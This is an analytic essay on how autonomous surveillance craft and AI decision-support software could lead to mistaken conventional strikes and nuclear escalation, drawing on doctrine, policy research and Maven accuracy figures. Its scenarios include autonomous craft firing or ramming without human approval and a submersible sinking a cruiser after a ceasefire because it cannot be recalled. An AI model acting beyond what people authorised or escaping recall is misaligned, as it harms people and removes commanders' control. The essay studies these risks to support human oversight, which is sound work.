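# Accidental escalation through autonomous surveillance and AI decision support in conventional strike forces

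## How a surveillance report becomes a strike

Accidental escalation is the growth of a conflict through a mistaken or unauthorised act. Armed forces have always run this risk, but two changes have given it a new form. Many now watch their rivals with observation platforms, which are uncrewed aircraft, ships, submarines and satellites assigned to observe and report, not to attack. Many also feed data from these platforms into decision-support systems (DSS), software that describes a situation to a commander, predicts what comes next or recommends targets and actions. The worry is that a false report or bad advice from a DSS leads to a conventional (non-nuclear) strike against a nuclear-armed state, and that the people in charge would not have ordered it had they known the facts.

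The strike chain is the series of steps from detection through identification, target approval and weapon assignment to launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the common targeting manual of the US armed forces, divides it into find, fix, track, target and engage, followed by an assessment of the damage. Other countries divide the chain differently, and in practice staffs run some steps at the same time or repeat them. The US version is public in some detail, so an invented example can follow it closely.

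### One launcher, from camera to missile

During a crisis between two nuclear-armed neighbours, one keeps an unarmed drone circling off the other's coast. Shortly before dawn, the drone's camera records a long, heavy vehicle, possibly a missile launcher, leaving a shelter some way inland.

Software usually makes the first pass over surveillance imagery because there is far too much for analysts to view. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, told CSIS, a Washington think tank, in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures. CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes the workflow on the US Defense Department's main platform of this kind. Maven runs image-recognition models on live drone and satellite feeds and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then confirms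 or rejects the label. At this point the object is only what US doctrine calls an "emerging target". The staff may pursue it at once, pass it to slower planning, keep watching, drop it or put it on a list of things nobody may strike.

If the staff pursue the vehicle, they try to identify it by pointing other sensors at it, perhaps a radar satellite and a radio listening post. Software can line up the reports by time and place and propose a match. People must judge from the vehicle's shape, emissions and other physical signs whether it is a launcher, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. That estimate determines how quickly the later steps must happen. If the sensors lose the vehicle, the staff must fix its position again and may have to find it again. Even a sound identification doesn't establish why the vehicle moved, since a launcher may leave its shelter to fire, to hide or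 for repairs.

The staff then add the launcher to the target database. They open an electronic folder in a central repository, which holds the intelligence, planning and legal material on one object under one identification number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use launchers, along with resupply vehicles, fuel stores and command links, as an example of a "target system". Software can do much of the filing. Palantir, which builds Maven's software, advertises a digital project board on which users with the right permissions move a target from identification through to execution. People decide whether the launcher belongs on the unrestricted target list, the restricted target list or the no-strike list.

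Intelligence agencies can also vet the entry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and direct it at targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have a dual use, because vetting every target would swamp the agencies. The agencies' doubts do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* notes that a longer Pentagon manual on target development has the staff consider how the adversary will react to losing the target. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlights the same manual's warning that careless work can have "negative strategic repercussions". Planners therefore know about the danger, but they may not have time to think about it at dawn, with the vehicle moving. Once an analyst's "possible launcher" has a number and a file,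 later readers may see the entry without learning that the analyst was unsure.

The DSS then recommends options. Maven can rank the aircraft and missile units within range by time to strike, distance and fuel. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a similar case. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list that shows confidence levels, sources and estimated harm to civilians, and asks for strike options. New intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use weapons already on station. The software suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. An authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the greater harm against the chance of losing the target. The memo objects that the system has framed the choice before the commander sees it. In the invented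 launcher case, the commander might see three ways to hit the launcher and no option to keep watching it.

People control approval more clearly than any other step in the chain. Operations staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when a force may shoot. Software can help estimate civilian harm, lawyers advise, and a commander decides. Some targets need higher approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes "sensitive" targets, where the expected harm to civilians exceeds national-level thresholds or a strike might have bad political consequences. This safeguard depends on the earlier steps, because if the folder describes an ordinary conventional launcher, the staff may see no reason to refer the target to a minister.

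Haste can make human review superficial. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells a fictional story in which an analyst has three minutes to review a file, skips part of the evidence and passes the case to a command that quickly approves it. Airwars campaigns on civilian harm and wrote the story to make a point, so it illustrates the fear but doesn't show how often such things happen.

Weapon assignment and launch come last, although under US doctrine staff choose the weapon before the strike is approved and send the order afterwards. The gap between assignment and launch is closing. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan (2026) reports a company representative's account of software that sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. The Joint Chiefs of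 Staff require the target's identity to be checked again before and during the engagement. A pilot overhead might notice during this check that something is wrong, but a missile crew two hundred kilometres away has only a set of coordinates to go on.

The drone in this story is unarmed, so its report must at least go through others before a strike. When one craft can both find and hit a target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

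### What a decision-support system adds

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes three functions, any or all of which one system may perform. A system describes when it sorts and flags information, such as by identifying a vehicle as a launcher. It predicts when it forecasts, for example, that the launcher will reach a firing position within forty minutes. It recommends when it proposes an action, such as striking now with a particular battery. An error in the description will usually make the prediction and recommendation wrong too, because both are based on it.

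Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, point out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that software may predict a missile's point of impact very well, because physics governs it, but still fail to infer what people intend. In a crisis, the commander most needs to know the intention behind the launcher's movement. They add that the layout of a screen or the wording of a summary may push a commander towards escalation even if the system recommends nothing.

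An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so if it mistakes a crane for a launcher, it attacks the crane. With a decision support system (DSS), the main safeguard is the person who receives the output, because the same mistake leads to harm only if that person believes it and acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun stress.

Central decision support is a DSS that merges reports from many sensors and serves many units. One US command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer has described a single system replacing "about eight or nine" that people used to move detections between by hand. Merging can catch mistakes, since an analyst who sees camera and radar data side by side will notice when they disagree, but it can also spread them. If an object wrongly labeled as a launcher enters the common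 picture, the air force, the navy and the missile brigade all see a launcher, and their agreement looks like confirmation even though they all rely on the same camera. The manual transfers were slow and surely introduced errors, but they gave people several chances to question a label.

### Where the person stands, and when the decision falls

Much of the debate about human control concerns whether a person is *in the loop* or *on the loop*. A process with a person in the loop stops at some point until that person acts, whereas one with a person on the loop continues by itself while the person watches and can intervene. On the same equipment, the difference can be a single setting. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the operator of the Patriot air-defence missile engages the target in manual mode, while the system does so independently in "auto-fire" mode.

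The phrase "in the loop" also doesn't specify what the person knows. Palantir's UK defence lead told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop and that the customer decides, within the law, how far to automate targeting. Used this way, the phrase covers both an analyst with an hour and three independent sources and a pilot with a thumb on the weapon release. In the fuller sense, a human-control requirement is a rule or design feature that makes a strike depend on an *informed* decision by an authorised person.

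A commander may also authorise a strike long before any launcher appears. For time-sensitive targets, which are fleeting or dangerous enough to need an immediate response, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise deciding as much as possible in advance and giving authority to the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crew. The U.S. Air Force expects adversaries to disrupt its communications and wants its people ready to act when they cannot reach higher commanders. In the example, a general might sign an order on Monday that lets a regional post strike any launcher preparing to fire, and a major might apply it on Thursday. The general would have authorised the strike without seeing the vehicle. This is reasonable for a target that can vanish in minutes, but the strike then depends almost entirely on identifying the vehicle correctly.

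### Two ways for a strike to go wrong

If the major had no such delegation, mistook "strike recommended" on the screen for an order and fired, the strike would be unauthorised, because nobody entitled to order it had done so. A strike would also be unauthorised if a software fault sent a firing command to the battery and the crew obeyed it.

In another version of this case, the vehicle is a mobile crane, but the software labels it a launcher. The analyst agrees, and the target folder records a launcher. The lawyer reviews a strike on a launcher and finds it lawful, and the commander approves it. This is a mistakenly authorised strike, meaning one that a person properly ordered while relying on false information.

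A rule that no weapon fires without the commander's personal approval, backed by a lock on the launch circuit, stops the major. It does not protect the people in the crane, because the commander may decide carefully and well whether to destroy a launcher without knowing that the target has been misidentified as one. A second signature adds little if the second officer is reading the same display. A check on the facts that does not rely on the same sensor or software would help, as would a person with the time and standing to reject the machine's answer. Blanchard and Bruun therefore want safeguards for DSS to concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what they see. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this harder. So does time pressure, because a real launcher might fire while the staff are making sure.

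### Kinds of escalation

*Understanding Escalation* (2025), by researchers at the US policy institute RAND, uses a definition of escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Escalation is deliberate when a government means to cross that threshold, for instance by destroying the launcher to show that it will go further. It is inadvertent when the government intends the act but not the consequence, for instance when it regards the strike as routine self-defence and does not foresee that its rival treats any attack on the mainland as the start of a general war. Escalation is accidental when it follows from "mistaken or unauthorized actions", in the wording of the SIPRI paper.

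The distinction matters because a government has to understand its opponent's thresholds to avoid inadvertent escalation, but to avoid accidental escalation it mainly has to prevent the act, as RAND notes. RAND's examples of accidents are a malfunctioning bomb that hits the wrong target and a soldier who uses force against orders. A mistakenly authorised strike does not fit easily with these examples, because the commander meant to fire. SIPRI's wider wording covers it and seems the better choice for this subject, because a faulty DSS would most obviously contribute false information.

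These categories will be little comfort to the state that is struck. RAND expects that a state that sees an opponent cross an important threshold will probably presume the opponent did so on purpose, especially in a war or an intense crisis. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have begun without leaders' authorisation. This is a fair reason to temper alarm, since both governments still have choices to make after the crane burns. But the argument concerns whole wars, and it offers less reassurance about leaders who authorise force based on a false picture of events.

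### When a conventional strike has strategic effect

A strike has strategic consequences when it affects a state's nuclear forces, warning systems, command or leadership, or whether major powers go to war. The size of the explosion matters less. RAND ranks threats to national survival, the leadership and the survival of the nuclear deterrent among the most potent causes of escalation.

Conventional strikes can hit nuclear forces because of entanglement, the use of the same bases, sensors, weapons or command links for conventional and nuclear tasks. According to SIPRI, US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. If the vehicle leaving its shelter is an Iskander launcher, the software can identify it correctly and the analyst can confirm the identification, yet the type of warhead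 on board may remain unknown. If the launcher is then struck, the attacker believes it has destroyed a conventional weapon, while the other side believes an attack on its nuclear deterrent has begun.

The danger of that belief depends on which state holds it. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack, which leaves little time to discover a mistake. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also includes attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. However, according to SIPRI, large and varied arsenals will probably stay secure in the near term, and the danger is greater for smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. Losing one launcher would barely weaken a large arsenal, but a government with few launchers might interpret the same loss as the start of a disarming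 attack and feel pressure to use the rest while it still could.

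## Theories of how surveillance craft and faulty advice could lead to a strike

Researchers have few real cases to study, so most argue from premises. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds logical arguments both for and against the view that AI makes nuclear war more likely, and too little evidence to choose between them. A scenario built from such arguments can be no more likely than its least likely step. The literature describes six main ways a surveillance flight or software advice could lead to an unwanted strike, and a real crisis could combine several of them.

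In 1991 the political scientist Barry Posen traced inadvertent escalation to three causes. The first is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less secure, and the rival cannot tell whether those efforts are defensive. The second is the fog of war, the confusion that surrounds information in a conflict. The third is military doctrine that favours attack. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, argues that AI aggravates all three because it shortens the time for decisions, floods leaders with unverified information and helps conventional weapons find nuclear ones. Johnson also argues that a new technology affects escalation only as far as it changes what each side expects of the other in battle, so beliefs about a system can matter more than its performance.

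### A false report

In the most direct route to a strike, an observation platform sends back a factually wrong report, the staff accept it, a commander with authority to strike acts on it, and the missile hits something the rival values. The crane that software labelled a launcher is an example.

Hoffman and Kim, in a 2023 brief for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explain why nobody can rule out the initial error. An AI system predicts from patterns in data, so it always has some chance of failing, and engineers who protect it against one kind of failure may worsen another. Errors are also harder to prevent because crises are rare. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), Klare and Liang point out that designers of nuclear warning software must train it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones to use. The software may then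 learn quirks of the simulation and misclassify a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear one. Software that looks for launchers can be trained on more real data, though presumably little of it shows a rival's forces at the start of a war.

An enemy can also cause such errors deliberately. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how false data can make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, and how an enemy could tamper with a system's training data. Johnson imagines outsiders who want two rivals to fight spreading false reports that missiles are leaving their garrison. Hoffman and Kim suggest that commanders who discover tampering may begin to doubt whether their other forces would work or survive, and may escalate on purpose if war looks imminent.

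Still, wrong reports are far more common than strikes based on them. For a strike to follow, the error has to get past the analyst and any second sensor, and the commander must choose to act now rather than look again. Writers on this subject often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would trust the software too much to doubt it. Checking a warning also takes time, and SIPRI notes that neighbours such as India and Pakistan have less of it because missiles between them have a short way to fly. The error rate determines how often people receive a wrong answer, but whether a strike follows therefore depends mostly on how they respond.

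### When a rival takes a watcher for an attacker

The state being watched can also make the mistake. It may take its rival's unarmed surveillance craft for an armed one, or recognise it as a surveillance craft and conclude that an attack is coming. It then fires at the craft, at the ship or base that controls it, or at the forces it expects to attack, and the rival retaliates.

Klare and Liang are especially concerned about drones near nuclear weapons. Armed forces may come to rely on autonomous swarms for conventional strikes deep in enemy territory, so a swarm near nuclear forces would arouse suspicion even if it carried only cameras. Correctly identifying the drones as unarmed might not ease the alarm, because a mobile launcher survives by hiding and tracking it is much of what an attack requires. Klare and Liang expect reconnaissance swarms, together with software that processes radar,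 satellite and electronic data, to endanger launchers on land sooner than submarines. A government could therefore correctly judge that the drones make its launchers vulnerable but wrongly conclude that someone means to attack them, which is Posen's security dilemma in a new setting.

Researchers disagree about how vulnerable the launchers are. Horowitz notes that an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass their positions to its weapons and strike before they moved again. But Horowitz and colleagues accept that leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that automation threatens their deterrent may raise alert levels or let lower commanders launch. Johnson finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate projections.

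Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines such a misreading during a war over Taiwan. An American warship's AI system classifies a Chinese reconnaissance swarm as an imminent attack and strikes first. Chinese software classifies that strike as deliberate escalation and recommends a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the operators fully understand the situation. The first half is believable, since a ship has little time to establish whether approaching drones carry explosives. The second half requires China to let software set off a nuclear weapon. That is hard to reconcile with the account in Kroenig and Massa (2021), *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, a critique of the entanglement argument. They write that Chinese units do not routinely hold warheads and would receive them from the country's top military body only in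 a crisis.

This theory seems weakest where surveillance is routine. Kroenig and Massa point out that Russia regularly flies nuclear-capable bombers near the borders of the United States and its allies, and that hardly any serious Western analyst would favor responding with a nuclear strike. But a drone that first appears over a small arsenal during a crisis has no history of routine flights to make it look normal. The theory would also hold if the rival responded only with a conventional missile fired at the drone's control ship.

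### Retaliation for a lost craft

A state may shoot down or seize a craft even when it knows the craft is only watching, or the two sides' craft may collide. For either incident to escalate, the owner must then choose to retaliate against something more than a machine.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes five hypothetical crises, one of which starts with a collision over the South China Sea. An American fighter and four autonomous armed aircraft fly through a zone that China claims the right to police, and a Chinese drone harasses them. Software on one of the autonomous aircraft classifies the drone as a danger to the fighter's pilot. The aircraft is too close to fire, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more uncrewed patrols.

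If a collision involving an uncrewed craft kills nobody, Leys expects less public demand for revenge than after the death of a pilot. But because less is at stake, both governments may also send patrols that they would not have sent with people aboard. Leys concludes that autonomous craft may make such crises more likely but less dangerous. The net effect on the risk of a strike depends on the size of each change, which nobody knows. If uncrewed patrols led to five times as many collisions, and each collision were a third as likely to lead to a strike, the total risk would rise by two-thirds.

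Uncertainty about the cause of an incident can help to end it. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian–Turkish border shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians, and Russia suggests that the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, which nobody can verify. Turkey demands American military action, but the United States wants to avoid a war and can treat the shooting as a possible accident, asking for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb", Leys writes. A government worried about its credibility might still retaliate, and a state that had fired on purpose could also claim a malfunction.

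The owner's motive is the doubtful step here, since a drone is a poor reason for a war. A motive to strike is stronger if the craft does damage. Klare and Liang consider an autonomous craft that hits a nuclear delivery system because of a mechanical failure or a software defect. If the other side is on high alert, it might interpret the hit as a limited escalation or, at worst, as the start of a large conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Dependence on the craft also matters. Johnson's 2021 article describes a paradox in which a force's heavy reliance on a vulnerable resource, such as digital information, gives both sides a reason to strike first. A commander whose only view of enemy launchers comes from three drones might see the loss of one as an attempt to blind the force before an attack.

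### Advice that ignores strategic effect

A DSS can contribute to escalation even when everything it displays is correct. It might recommend striking a radar, command post or launcher because destroying it would help in the conventional battle. A commander might then approve the strike without knowing the most important fact, that the target also serves the rival's nuclear forces. This is closer to inadvertent than to accidental escalation, because the strike hit the target the commander intended.

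Klare and Liang assume that military staff would normally check how a limited strike would affect strategic forces. They accept that a decision support system could help by assessing more options, faster, and considering more factors. But software that is badly written or trained on incomplete data could underweight nuclear risks and lead to unintended strikes on nuclear command sites. If the weapons are also partly autonomous, the planners and the weapon operators may each assume that the other group has made this check.

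Accidental escalation can also happen without any fault in the software. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes on command, communication and warning systems that are meant to weaken a rival's conventional operations but also degrade its control of nuclear weapons. Acton thinks the danger is growing as conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons improve and nuclear forces rely more on systems that conventional forces also use. The United States has kept fewer backup systems since the Cold War to save money, and Chinese, Russian and American doctrines all include attacks on such systems. In a war over the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops, Acton expects the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia to buy time for reinforcements.

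A system can become a target without changing. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best means of detecting the launch of a boost-glide weapon, which a rocket lifts and which then glides to its target at very high speed. Acton reasons that if the United States deploys conventional gliders, Russian satellites that may have had no role in conventional war will gain one, and the United States will have a reason to attack them. A DSS that ranked targets by their value in the conventional battle would move those satellites up its list. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes a Chinese counterpart to the Iskander problem, in which American forces hunt DF-26 missiles they believe to be conventional but destroy nuclear weapons.

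Ukraine has shown that conventional attacks can reach a state's nuclear forces. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. SIPRI cites sources on an attack near the Engels bomber base in March 2025 and on Operation Spider's Web that June. Both came after Russia approved its 2024 doctrine, which includes a clause on uncrewed aircraft.

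Ukraine chose these targets deliberately, so the attacks provide little evidence about faulty software. They are relevant to the final step of the theory, because Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Evidently a conventional attack on nuclear forces does not lead to nuclear use by itself. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. If American drones hit the same radar, the attacker would own the missiles Russia most fears, and Russia would be less able to detect them.

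Large, well-known sites are the least convincing examples of this route. Planners know what an early-warning radar is for and are very unlikely to leave its purpose out of a target folder. Mobile launchers and shared communication links are more plausible examples, because the attacker may never have known about their nuclear role.

### A strike with no human decision

A report or recommendation can cause a strike without a human decision only if something connects it to a weapon that fires by itself. A government might make this connection on purpose, which would authorise some class of strikes in advance, even if doing so was unwise. A fault might also create the connection, in which case the strike would be unauthorised.

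Armed forces are tempted to remove the pause for approval because it slows their response. Leys cites the Phalanx, a gun that serves as a last line of defense on US warships. Crews can set it to engage incoming missiles automatically because they might lose the ship if they waited. Another reason is that an enemy would probably attack satellites and other communication links early in a war, and autonomous craft can keep operating without them.

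Leys combines these pressures in a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China. An autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and their diagnostic logs, so neither government can establish what happened. In the war that follows, each side wrecks much of the other's communications. Before losing contact, the United States sends stealthy autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the governments agree a ceasefire, but a submersible that cannot receive the news sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit that they cannot recall the craft, and China breaks off the talks. A government cannot credibly promise peace if it is unable to stop its own weapons. Leys draws here on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that coercion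 needs credible assurances as well as credible threats.

Leys also imagines autonomous sentries replacing American soldiers on the border between the Koreas. Soldiers deter an attack partly because their deaths would draw the United States into the war. Machines would lack this deterrent effect, so Washington might program them to strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed the border, and to cut contact with their commanders at that moment. A computer glitch or a large exercise could then start a war. In the remaining crisis, which has less to do with accidents, stealthy autonomous aircraft make it easier for a president to enforce a threat against a dictatorship that is attacking its own people.

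Horowitz and colleagues worry most about an autonomous weapon hitting part of a regional command system that is linked to the strategic one. They add that autonomous cyber tools might "stumble into" sensitive military networks.

This route to a strike requires a government to accept automatic fire where it could have kept a person in charge. A ship under missile attack has no good alternative to automatic fire, but a strike on a rival's coast can usually wait a few minutes for approval, unless the target is about to disappear or the communications link has failed. The most credible case is therefore craft sent where orders cannot reach them.

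### Two automated forces reacting to each other

Even if each side's software follows its rules exactly, the two systems may interact badly. One system responds to a rival's move, the rival's system responds in turn, and the exchange moves too fast for the people in charge to keep up. Leys compares this with the "flash crashes" that critics blame on trading algorithms, in which programs set off a round of selling among themselves before anyone notices. Neither government knows how the other's software will behave, and neither fully knows how its own will. Leys doubts that experience would solve this, because both sides keep replacing their systems, and lessons from one pair may not apply to the next.

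Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each side answers a move with one that the other side's software scores as *k* times as threatening. If *k* is less than 1, the exchange dies out, so the theory requires *k* to be greater than 1. If *k* is 1.5, the tenth reply scores about 58 times as high as the opening move. Ten replies take less than two minutes at ten seconds each, or ten hours at an hour each. Speed does not make the exchange grow, but it removes the time in which a person could step in and answer more mildly.

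Johnson's 2025 paper describes a scenario in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's command software treats the collision as a provocation and recommends surveillance drones and the mobilisation of missile defences. Taiwan's software treats these moves as aggression and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. Within 48 hours the crisis has become a limited nuclear exchange. Johnson offers the scenario to reveal possible paths to war, and it does, but its timing makes it less plausible. Ships and missile batteries take hours to move, and in 48 hours leaders could speak to each other many times. The scenario depends on automated responses pushing diplomacy aside. Runaway exchanges seem more likely in cyber operations or air defence, where both sides can act within seconds.

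Machine speed could also cause harm before the two sides' autonomous systems ever meet. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government that fears losing too quickly to respond may put its nuclear forces on higher alert, delegate authority to field commanders or plan to strike first. A government could take these steps even if its rival's software is slower than it believes.

### The case that AI steadies a crisis

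Critics of these theories have several good arguments, the most basic being that surveillance can reduce uncertainty. Leaders who cannot see a rival's forces have to guess, and in a crisis they may fear the worst. Horowitz and colleagues argue that near real-time information could reassure them that no surprise attack is under way, and that a government that knows it is being watched has less reason to try one. In the case of the crane, another ten minutes of good pictures might have saved the people in it.

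Horowitz suggests that automation can also give leaders more time to think, because software that recognises a missile launch sooner eases the pressure for a hasty response. People who are tired, angry or badly trained make fatal mistakes in war, so the fair comparison for automated systems is with them rather than with perfection. Too little trust can also be dangerous, if officers ignore a good system that would have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz expects new military technology to pass through an early period of overconfidence, when the danger is greatest, then one of excessive distrust, and finally one in which users judge it about right.

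Horowitz also doubts that leaders would give up the decision. Many of the alarming scenarios depend on governments acting against their own wish to keep control of escalation. Armed forces test their equipment and want it to work, and the difficulty of validating AI has slowed its adoption in the US military. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI adds that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover a mistake.

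Kroenig and Massa dispute the claim that a conventional strike could lead to a nuclear response. Entanglement theorists often assume that a state which fears for its nuclear weapons must "use them or lose them". Kroenig and Massa call this a false dilemma, because the state could negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons, or send its submarines to sea and hide its launchers. A nuclear attack on an enemy that can retaliate would invite the disaster the state hoped to avoid, and there might not be time to launch one. If a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour is detected 100 kilometres away, the state has six minutes to verify the threat, inform its leaders, decide, send the order and launch. Kroenig and Massa also argue that weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles make a disarming strike harder, because the attacker has more targets to destroy. They find no case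 in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which such weapons led to nuclear escalation.

These arguments are stronger against the idea that one mistaken missile would soon bring on a nuclear war than against the idea that such a missile could be fired. The public promises of human control concern nuclear weapons, and Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional ones. A mistaken strike can also happen under human control, as when a commander approves an attack on a supposed launcher. SIPRI is less concerned that AI will remove people from decisions than that it will undermine the conditions in which they can use their judgement. The time that software saves may also disappear. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation that helps when only one side has it may do harm when both sides use it to react faster.

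Kroenig and Massa's reasoning also has limits. The six minutes apply to a state trying to launch before a bomber arrives, but the incidental attacks that Acton describes would take place during a conventional war, where leaders might have days to draw the wrong conclusion. Kroenig and Massa answer concerns about irrational leaders by saying that such people might launch for any reason, "including because it is Tuesday", but a rational leader can also choose badly on false information. They accept as plausible Posen's argument that a threatened state might make a nuclear accident more likely by putting its forces on alert or delegating launch authority. Conventional retaliation, one of their alternatives to nuclear use, would still mean fighting between nuclear-armed states.

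### Which premises researchers can test

With labeled pictures, engineers can measure how often software mistakes a crane for a launcher. Psychologists can give officers a wrong recommendation and count how many accept it. A force could also test whether its DSS neglects strategic effect by including sites with a known nuclear role in practice problems, then recording how often the software flags that role and how often reviewers notice when it doesn't.

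The reaction to a lost or misidentified craft is harder to study. Past incidents show what real governments did, but few involved autonomous craft. Surveys and wargames can vary one detail at a time, such as whether anybody died, though participants know no real lives depend on their choices. To study a runaway exchange between two sides' software, a force can run its own system against an imitation of its rival's. This could show that such an exchange is possible, but a test without escalation would be weak evidence of safety, because the rival's real system is secret and changes.

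No experiment can establish whether a government would use nuclear weapons after a mistaken conventional strike. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but less than it may seem. If there had been thirty comparable, independent crises, each with a nuclear risk of almost 10 per cent, there would still have been a one-in-twenty chance that none ended in nuclear use.

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack will avoid risky uses of AI in their nuclear forces, while more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, will find automation more tempting. Researchers could test this over the coming years by comparing these states, but the comparison would depend on how much the governments reveal about their systems, and the most vulnerable have the strongest reasons for secrecy.

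## Tests of machine recognition and the arithmetic of false alarms

Recognition software can miss a launcher, which leaves the commander unaware of it. It can also raise a false alarm, such as flagging a crane as a launcher, which sends the wrong object into the strike chain. Armed forces publish few counts of either error, and the public figures often combine the two in one score.

Scores also depend on how specific the software's labels must be. Pierson (2026), the author of *Sensing the Threat*, is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite imagery for the US government. Pierson notes that an analyst can often make do with "tank" or "truck", but that targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and a mistake at that level can have legal and escalation consequences. For the vehicle that left its shelter before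 dawn, "large truck" would be correct but too general to be of much use.

### The older Pentagon figures

Maven was correct roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited again during the Iran war. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures do not separate misses from false alarms, so nobody can use them to calculate how often an object that Maven flagged was harmless.

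A change of viewpoint can impair recognition as much as bad weather can. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a trial of an experimental target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. The program did well when the data came from one sensor that viewed the scene at a slant, and the task was to find a lone surface-to-surface missile. Engineers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. With this data, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. Because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, the trial cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. A force that watches missiles with both coastal drones and satellites will routinely encounter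 both changes.

Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven describes similar failures in operations. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. On one raid, though, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

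Such failures can be temporary. Manson recalls in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images, had the models retrained overnight, and began to find targets. Retraining requires new examples, which become available every day during a war but would not be available in the first hours of a crisis.

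### What tests from 2026 add

Recent official and semi-official accounts of Maven describe progress but give no new accuracy figure. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since a series of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This comparison measures output per person, not the rate of mistakes. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy" in telling objects from non-objects. The agency has also begun to accredit image-recognition models against formal criteria, and had passed two, one of them Maven's, when MeriTalk reported on the scheme. There are therefore reasons to think the 60 per cent figure is out of date, but no public basis for saying by how much.

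Pierson considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. Pierson bases that judgement mainly on spotting changes across wide areas and following objects over time, and is more cautious about identification good enough for targeting, because rivals modify their equipment and camouflage, and a model trained on a fixed set of pictures soon goes out of date.

Outside researchers publish test results, usually as average precision. This score, from 0 to 100, reflects how many of the objects a detector finds, how well it ranks real objects above false ones and how accurately it draws boxes around them. A score of 30 therefore does not mean that 30 per cent of the labels were correct.

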